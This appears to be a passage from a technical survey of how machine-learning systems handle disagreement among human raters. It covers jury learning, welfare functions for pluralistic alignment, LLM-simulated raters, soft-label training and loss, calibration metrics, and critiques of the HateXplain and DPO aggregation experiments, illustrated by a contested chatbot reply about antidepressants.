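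Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, retested jury learning with a newer language model on five datasets. They compared it with several other methods, including their own DEM-MoE, which sends each prediction to a few specialized subnetworks chosen partly by the rater's demographics. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse at predicting individual raters' responses on the toxicity data, which Gordon and colleagues had also used. When Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each comment, the methods performed similarly on that dataset.

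The retest's data split may explain part of the poor result. Only 40% of the toxicity raters appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85–92% in the other datasets. The model has no personal embedding for a rater it wasn't trained on, so it has to rely on the text and the rater's groups. Jury learning normally avoids this problem because it fills the jury with raters from the training data. The poor result is therefore a greater concern for extending the method to new raters than for its ordinary use.

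### Who designs the jury

Whoever assigns the seats can decide the outcome. In the antidepressant example, a developer who wanted the reply to pass could choose jury A and describe it as a balanced panel with medical expertise. The developer could also use the counterfactual search to find out how many seats to change.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude a relevant group, or choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They also warn that a platform might blame its jury for decisions the platform is responsible for. They propose publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries in a public version of the tool. This wouldn't stop a developer from choosing badly, but critics could see the choice and measure its effect. With a classifier trained on majority labels, critics would first have to find out who rated the data.

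To judge whether a jury's composition is fair, we need to know why the jurors should have a say. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes treating raters' answers as evidence from giving raters the authority to decide, and places jury learning in the second category. The moderators gave both kinds of reason. Seven gave certain groups more seats because of their relevant experience or knowledge, and six because the groups had been marginalized or harmed. For the antidepressant reply, pharmacists can give good evidence on whether two weeks is long enough, but patients have a stronger claim to decide how much risk a chatbot should take on their behalf.

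Assigning jury seats by group can also encourage stereotyping, as if any Black woman could speak for all Black women. Gordon and colleagues respond that they model individuals, draw different people for each jury, and show how much members of the same group disagree. But they concede that the single final verdict can still hide this variation.

*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that US law prohibits evaluating prospective jurors by race or sex. Gordon and colleagues want outsiders to be able to contest a jury's makeup, much as parties in a US court can object when the other side removes a juror on improper grounds. They use race and sex to include people, while the court rule is meant to prevent exclusion, but with only twelve seats, adding someone from one group means leaving out someone from another.

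A developer who assigns jury seats by group also can't reliably include dissenters who share no recorded trait, and the three strict raters may not share one. The developer could seat them individually, but choosing them after reading their ratings would amount to choosing the verdict.

### When the jury overrules its own minority

Changing who sits on a jury does not protect the jurors who lose the vote. Averaging scores instead of counting votes can let a minority overrule the majority. If three jurors score a comment 4 and nine score it 0, the mean is 1, which counts as toxic under the study's cut-off. The nine jurors who want to keep the comment can't lower the mean any further, since 0 is the lowest score.

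*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a research agenda for AI that serves people with different values, turns the final step into an explicit choice. Each juror j assigns a value to a reply y to a prompt x, and a welfare function w combines the values:

w(x, y) = w(j₁(x, y), …, jₙ(x, y))

Suppose a chatbot has to choose between the direct and the cautious answer about antidepressants. Eight jurors value the direct answer at 10 and the cautious one at 6. The other four value them at 1 and 7.

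| Welfare function | Direct | Cautious | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.0 | 6.3 | Direct |
| Nash (geometric mean) | 4.6 | 6.3 | Cautious |
| Lowest value | 1 | 6 | Cautious |

The average favors the direct answer even though four jurors think it is nearly worthless. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) studies how to train on feedback from several parties. It warns about this weakness of averages and uses Nash welfare as its main example. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another option, the generalized Gini function, which ranks people from worst off to best off and gives the most weight to the worst off.

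These rules protect a minority but are more sensitive to errors. If the chatbot follows the lowest value, one bad prediction about a juror can block an answer that everyone would accept. Gordon and colleagues chose the median of many juries to avoid depending on one prediction.

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a system in which thirty jurors rank several candidate replies and a voting rule picks the winner, and tests how much the choice of rule matters. Each juror has a personal reward model, built as a weighted mix of a few shared components, so adding a juror requires only a small set of comparisons.

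Freedman simulated the jurors in the test, giving them moral priorities meant to resemble those of people in the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and estimated each juror's weights from 20 comparisons. Juries from one century chose the same reply under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, while juries drawn from all three centuries did so for only one of three questions. The choice of rule therefore mattered more when the jury was diverse. On a question about marriage, for example, the mixed juries most often chose one reply under plurality and instant-runoff voting, but another under the Borda and Copeland rules. Because Freedman set the moral priorities by hand, the test illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show much about how often the voting rule would change a real jury's choice.

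Freedman also excludes outdated jurors by keeping only those from the last ω rounds of recruitment. Otherwise, someone who rated comments in 2021 could remain on juries indefinitely. If the population's values move by at most δ between rounds, keeping older jurors adds at most (ω − 1)δ / 2 to the distance between the jury's values and the public's. With five rounds, this limit is 2δ. Using fewer rounds keeps the jury more current but leaves fewer jurors to represent the population.

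### Juries played by language models

When a dataset has too few raters from a group, a developer might ask an LLM to answer as a member of that group. This is much cheaper than recruiting more raters, but the model's answers come from its general training instead of a particular person's ratings.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested how well 23 models predict ratings of the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness of short texts. They compared each model's predicted distribution of ratings with a demographic group's actual ratings, with and without prompting the model to answer as a member of that group. Without a demographic prompt, the models matched White and college-educated raters best.

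For models trained to follow instructions, the prompt reduced similarity to some of the groups it was meant to represent. For offensiveness ratings, similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, and similarity to Black women by 0.087. A fall of 0.074 is equivalent to misplacing another 30% of the ratings by one step on the five-point rating scale.

The models seem to have exaggerated or invented group differences. Black raters' offensiveness scores were 0.052 above the overall average on a 0-to-1 scale, but the prompt raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's scores were only 0.003 above average, and the prompt raised the models' scores by 0.039. Prompting moved base models, which have not had instruction training, closer to every group's ratings, though they started further from the human ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues covered only three English tasks, and the harm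 was mainly on offensiveness.

Xu and colleagues were more optimistic about simulated raters. Their best model, Llama 3.3 70B, predicted ratings better than always guessing the dataset's average on three of five datasets, but worse on politeness and on doctor-patient conversations. They found no general gap in accuracy between large and small groups. This is compatible with the other study, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still become less accurate for one of them when told to imitate that group. Xu and colleagues still advise against substituting simulated ratings for diverse human judgments.

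Other recent "juries" are panels of LLMs that don't represent any people. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combines nine small models and scores them against a single correct answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) selects LLM judges for each item by their predicted reliability. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which looks for faulty steps in AI reasoning, a panel of leading models scored about the same with two members as with five, because GPT-5.4 determined the verdict regardless of the other members. That isn't a problem when a reasoning step is either valid or faulty, but on the 20 contested chatbot replies, a panel like this could report a confident verdict without consulting anyone who shares the strict raters' concern.

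## Soft-label training and experiments that vary aggregation

Jury learning needs a model of every rater. A much simpler way to keep part of the disagreement is to train an ordinary classifier on the share of raters who chose each answer. The training target for the antidepressant reply is then 70% safe and 30% unsafe, instead of "safe". This method needs only a count of the answers to each item, and it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

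### The loss and its minimum

Suppose a share pₖ of the raters chose category k, and the classifier gives that category a probability of qₖ. The soft-label cross-entropy loss for the item is

L = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

A hard label is the special case where one share is 1 and the others are 0. For the antidepressant reply, with q as the predicted chance of "unsafe", the loss is

L = −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

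Its slope, −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.3. The table compares this loss with the loss for the majority label.

| Predicted chance of "unsafe" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the hard label "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 0, so training pushes the classifier toward certainty that the reply is safe.

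The soft-label loss never reaches zero on a contested item. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, split it into two parts:

L = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of the raters' answers, measures how divided the raters are, and training can't change it. The other part, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the raters' distribution and is zero only when the two are identical.

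### Training on every rating separately

A developer can get the same result without calculating any shares, by treating each rating as a separate training example with a hard label. If nₖ of an item's n raters chose category k, the losses for that item add up to

−Σₖ nₖ log qₖ = n × L

This is the soft-label loss multiplied by the number of ratings. If every item has ten ratings, the two methods have the same minimum. If some items have ten ratings and others have three, each item with ten counts more than three times as much as each item with three, unless the developer divides each item's loss by its number of ratings.

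A third option is to draw one of the item's ratings at random on each pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that the expected loss is again L, although individual training steps are noisier on contested items.

Majority voting therefore removes the minority view, which hard labels don't do by themselves. When panels of nine voted on the contested replies in the earlier example, the share labeled "unsafe" fell from 30% to 10%. A classifier that can't tell those replies apart would learn to predict 0.1 instead of 0.3.

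This equivalence holds on average over many draws. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained an image classifier for 200 passes and measured its cross-entropy against the full distribution of human answers. The cross-entropy was 0.503 with a new draw on every pass and 0.669 when they kept each draw for 50 passes. One random rating per item is an unbiased sample of opinion, but a classifier can fit the random noise in that sample.

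### The threshold at deployment

A soft-label classifier that predicts 0.3 for the antidepressant reply has correctly learned how the raters split. But if the developer blocks only replies with predictions above 0.5, the reply still goes through, as it did under majority vote. On the 100 replies, a classifier that predicted every split perfectly would block 30, and the strict raters' objections to the other 20 would have no effect.

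The developer can choose a different threshold by comparing the costs of the two possible errors. Let m be the cost of showing a harmful reply and b the cost of blocking a harmless one. If q is the chance of harm, showing the reply has an expected cost of qm and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q)b. Blocking is cheaper when

q > b / (b + m)

If showing a harmful reply is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2 and the developer blocks all 50 replies. The developer lets the contested replies through only if showing a harmful reply is less than 7/3 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

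A classifier trained on the ten raters' majority labels doesn't allow this choice. It scores the contested replies near 0, the same as the plainly harmless ones, so no threshold separates them. With soft labels, the developer can also use a lower threshold for medical questions than for film recommendations without retraining the classifier.

The formula assumes that q is the chance of harm, but the classifier predicts the share of raters who would say "unsafe". The risk is much higher than 0.3 if two weeks is dangerously short for this drug, and it may be close to zero if the three objectors misread the instructions. The share is a more natural measure when the harm is that people find a reply offensive.

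A closer match to the raters can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose one classifier predicts 0.19 for the contested replies and another predicts 0.45. The first is closer to the true value of 0.3. That value is above the blocking threshold of 0.2, but only the second classifier blocks the replies. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that scores for matching human distributions do not measure decision quality.

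### From CIFAR-10H to current results

Much of the interest in soft labels goes back to CIFAR-10H, which Joshua Peterson and colleagues released in 2019. They collected about 50 human answers for each of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Classifiers trained on these distributions of answers performed better on images unlike those in the training data. In 2021, Alexandra Uma and colleagues surveyed methods for learning from disagreement and found that soft labels generally improved calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) adapted their training procedure to soft labels that each rater supplies.

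In most recent experiments, soft labels brought predictions closer to the distribution of raters' labels and had little effect on accuracy. The table includes ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether each of 3,113 statements follows from a text, and POPQUORN, in which about seven people rated the politeness of each text. A lower KL divergence means a closer match. The studies used different models, so only the two figures within a cell are comparable.

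| Data and study | Accuracy, hard → soft | KL divergence, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh | 85.7% → 86.9% | 0.575 → 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10H, sample rich in disputed images, Singh and colleagues | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI, Singh and colleagues | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| POPQUORN, Singh and colleagues | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| ChaosNLI, Kohli | 76.9% → 77.8% | 0.226 → 0.136 |

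(The last row comes from Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*.)

Singh and colleagues found a significant difference in accuracy only on ChaosNLI, and the difference Kohli found on the same data was not significant. Singh and colleagues also report that soft labels reduced KL divergence by 32% on average, but the reductions in their results are 32%, 13% and 16%, which average about 20%.

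Soft-label training has an advantage on this score because it minimizes KL divergence directly, so Kohli trained models on the answers of 80 raters and tested them against the other 20. Soft labels still had a lower divergence than the best version of label smoothing (0.171 against 0.212). Label smoothing needs no extra ratings and moves a fixed part of every hard label to the other categories. With 10% smoothing, the target for "unsafe" would be 0.05 for both the antidepressant reply and a recipe that nobody objects to. This makes a classifier less confident about every item without showing it which ones people disagree on.

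Some of the accuracy gains in older soft-label studies may have come from more accurate labels rather than from the use of soft labels. If six new people rate an image, their most common answer may correct a mistake in the original label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects by collecting new ratings of digit images and training models on either the new majority labels or the new soft labels. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the handwritten digits and about 33% of the ambiguous model-generated digits.

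On the handwritten digits that divided raters, the most accurate of their three networks scored 69.8% with the new majority labels and 73.7% or 74.7% with soft labels, depending on how they counted "unsure" answers. The simplest network scored 58.0% with majority labels and 58.9% or 57.1% with soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that soft labels improve accuracy somewhat but are more valuable for improving calibration on difficult images.

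Soft labels might lower accuracy on contested items. Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026), in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, trained models to classify the script of medieval Hebrew manuscripts, using one expert's graded scores as soft labels. On 97 pages where the expert saw a mixture of scripts, accuracy was 44.3% with hard labels and 24–28% with soft ones. The soft-label predictions were nevertheless closer to the expert's scores. The pages came from only 16 manuscripts, too few to confirm the loss in accuracy. The single "correct" label for such pages is partly a convention, since the expert had not clearly preferred one script.

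Training on rater disagreement does not seem to require complicated methods. In 2025, Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets. The two simplest ways of keeping disagreement, soft labels and separate ratings, outperformed the more complex ones.

### How many raters a soft label needs

A soft label from three people is a rough estimate. If 30% of a large pool would object to a reply, a panel of three will include none of them about a third of the time. Kohli tested how much this matters by training on random subsets of the 100 ChaosNLI raters. The table shows how much of the improvement from hard labels to 100-rater soft labels each subset achieved. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is more uncertain about items that divide people more.

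| Raters per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The pattern was similar in a test Kohli calls exploratory, on the 990 conversations in the less heavily rated part of DICES. Labels from three raters gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Three raters are enough to make a classifier less overconfident, but identifying the contested items takes more raters. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the results don't show whether a developer should spend a limited budget on more raters or more items.

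With few ratings, training on single answers drawn from the raters may work slightly better than training on the share of raters who chose each label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated panels of 5 to 50 raters on CIFAR-10H, and the methods that used one rating at a time had a lower average loss in all 12 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences remained significant.

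### How to score a predicted distribution

The choice of metric can change which method ranks first. Expected calibration error, the standard measure of calibration, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, where accuracy usually means matching the majority label.

Suppose one classifier predicts the exact split of ratings on each of the 100 replies, and a second gives the majority label with complete certainty. Measured against the majority labels, the first is right on all 100 replies but only 70% confident on 20 of them, so its calibration error is 0.06 (0.2 × 0.3), while the second's is 0. Measured against the 1,000 individual ratings, the first has an error of 0, and the second has an error of 0.06 because it is always certain but matches only 94% of the ratings. The standard measure, which uses majority labels, therefore favors the classifier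 that ignores the three objections.

Kohli found the same reversal in practice. On ChaosNLI, hard labels had a lower calibration error than soft labels when measured against majority labels (0.036 compared with 0.098), but a higher one when measured against the raters' distribution (0.090 compared with 0.031). On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a lower calibration error with soft labels (0.019 compared with 0.070), probably because people agree about most of those images.

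KL divergence is a better choice for anyone worried about ignored minorities, because it penalizes underestimating them more than overestimating them. If 30% of raters object to a reply, predicting 10% gives a divergence of 0.15 and predicting 50% gives 0.08. The Brier score, which adds up squared differences, is 0.08 for both. (The LeWiDi-2025 organizers' Manhattan distance is also the same for both.)

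On yes-or-no questions, entropy correlation doesn't distinguish a 30–70 split from a 70–30 split, because both have the same entropy. A classifier that predicts 70% unsafe for the antidepressant reply therefore gets the same credit as one that predicts 30%. An evaluator should also use a score that compares the distributions directly.

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), a position paper by Barbara Plank, observes that most papers introducing methods for learning from disagreement still test them against gold labels. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) tests its method against gold labels only on items with high agreement, where the right answer is fairly certain. This test is a sound way to check whether soft labels help with clear cases, but it can't show whether they preserve minority judgments.

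### The HateXplain experiment

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested soft labels on HateXplain, a dataset with much more disagreement. Three crowdworkers labeled each of its 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

Of the 950 contested posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) divided raters only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The paper's summary describes this as a share of all disagreement in HateXplain, although it covers only the test set. If disagreements were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels, a third would fall between these two, so they are somewhat concentrated there. The p-value printed beside the 42.6% tests whether the rate of disagreement depends on a post's final label, not whether disagreements are concentrated in this pair. Raters disagreed on 67.9% of the offensive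 posts, 50.5% of the hateful ones and 35.5% of the normal ones. Some of this difference is expected, since "offensive" lies between the other two categories and raters can dispute it from both sides.

Muhumuza and colleagues also looked for signs of careless reading. HateXplain's raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. At the hate/offensive boundary, 73.1% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words. Their average overlap was 0.586, close to the 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label. This is good evidence that raters who disagreed were reacting to the same words, though some may still have misunderstood the category definitions.

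The researchers then trained three versions of BERT. One learned from majority labels, one learned from soft labels, and one had a separate output head for each of 106 raters and averaged the heads' probabilities at the end.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Rater heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, posts raters agreed on | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
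| Accuracy, contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, hate/offensive boundary | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, contested posts labeled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong at the boundary | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

All three models were 22 to 28 points less accurate on contested posts. Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on any group of contested posts, and separate heads reduced it. Both methods lowered the models' confidence in their mistakes, which could help a platform decide which posts to send to a human moderator. But the paper reports confidence at the boundary only for wrong answers. If the heads' confidence were just as low for right answers, it would not help anyone find the mistakes.

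### Whether majority accuracy is a fair test

The accuracy figures apparently use the majority label as the right answer. With three raters per post, that label depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. Suppose 60% of a large pool would call a type of post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. Three random raters will split two to one for "hate speech" 43.2% of the time and two to one for "offensive" 28.8% of the time, so "hate speech" wins 60% of the split panels (43.2 / 72). A model that predicted the pool's opinion perfectly would always answer "hate speech", and it would be marked wrong on 40% of the posts with split panels.

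With two possible labels, the best possible accuracy on split three-rater panels equals the pool's majority share. If the pool divides 60/40 on every post, a perfect model is right on 60% of the split panels and 77% of the unanimous ones (0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³)). The model is therefore 17 points less accurate on "contested" posts, even though the pool is no more divided about them than about the others. Some of the 22- to 28-point gaps in HateXplain could likewise come from the small panels, but measuring how much would require more raters per post.

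Majority accuracy is a fair test for a platform that intends to enforce the majority's verdict, but a poor test of methods meant to keep minority views. A soft-label model that gives "hate speech" 55% and "offensive" 45% scores the same as one that gives "hate speech" 99%. If a head correctly predicts that its rater will dissent, the final average can hide that prediction. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this problem with averaging and say they did not test jury learning partly because HateXplain lacks demographic information about its raters.

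A fairer test would compare each predicted distribution with the raters' answers, and each head with its own rater. The paper reports neither comparison. On contested posts, predictions matched a minority label 29.1% of the time with majority-label training, 30.8% with soft labels and 30.7% with the heads. The experiment is therefore good evidence that soft labels change little if a system still outputs only the most probable category, but it doesn't establish that soft labels failed to preserve the raters' disagreement.

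Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to come earlier, when people rate the posts. They recommend using a graded scale of harm and recruiting more raters, with proper pay and mental-health support, from the communities that the posts attack. These may be good ideas, but the experiment doesn't test them.

### Five ways of handling disagreement in chatbot training

In the most direct experiment on aggregation, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on the same ratings combined in different ways. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, they recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five prompts about gender, each with a chatbot's response, and rated the responses from 1 to 5 on toxicity and four other qualities. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, about three per response.

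Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of their outputs from 0 to 1. The table shows how far each method lowered toxicity compared with the untrained models. The number of labels is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Method | Toxicity labels available | Change in toxicity |
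|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did (0.242 / 0.158 = 1.53). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a signal that majority vote suppresses.

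However, keeping all ratings provided about three times as many labels as majority vote and about 20 times as many as keeping only the unanimous items. The paper doesn't give the number of training pairs for each method.

Two of the other results help separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of aggregation. Using one rater's answer provides the same kind of label as keeping all ratings, but about a third as many, and it was even less effective than majority vote. More ratings therefore probably helped. But averaging, which like majority vote produces one label per response, achieved about 85% of the gain from majority vote to keeping all ratings. A larger number of labels can't easily explain that gain.

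A more likely explanation is that majority vote works badly with three raters and five options. If the raters score a response 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and a random tie-break will choose the 5 a third of the time. The average is 2.67, which rounds to 3. When raters often disagree, taking the majority vote of three scores is close to picking one rater's score at random, and those two methods did have similar results.

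This weakens the case that preserving minority views made the chatbots less toxic. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though an average doesn't preserve a minority view as a separate judgment. The outcome is also based on GPT-4o-mini's toxicity judgments, which don't measure how well the chatbots reflect the people who disagreed. To test that, the researchers would have to train on equal numbers of pairs and then ask the dissenting raters to judge the new outputs.

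The comparison of rating scales has a similar problem. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the three-point scale and 0.198 with the two-point scale. Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales by merging the original answers, and they dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, so that version had fewer ratings as well as less detail.

Models trained on women's ratings were also 0.035 less toxic than models trained on an equal number of men's ratings. The difference between using majority vote and keeping all ratings was more than twice as large in this experiment, at 0.084, although it includes the effect of unequal amounts of data.

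### What a soft label leaves out

A soft label records how many people disagreed, but not who they were. Soft labels, like ratings published without rater codes, can't show whether the same three people objected to all 20 contested replies.

The shares also depend on who was on the panel. Suppose three in ten raters hold the strict standard, but the developer learns that half of the chatbot's users do. If the individual ratings are available, the developer can give the strict raters more weight and raise the target for the contested replies to 50%. The soft labels alone don't show which objections came from the strict raters.

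A soft label also doesn't record why anyone objected. If one of ten raters clicks "unsafe" by accident, that adds the same ten points to "unsafe" as a pharmacist's considered warning. If the three strict raters had all misread the instructions, the classifier would learn their mistake as a 30% probability of "unsafe".

Developers can avoid most of these losses by keeping the individual records that perspectivist annotation requires, and they can still calculate the shares from those records.
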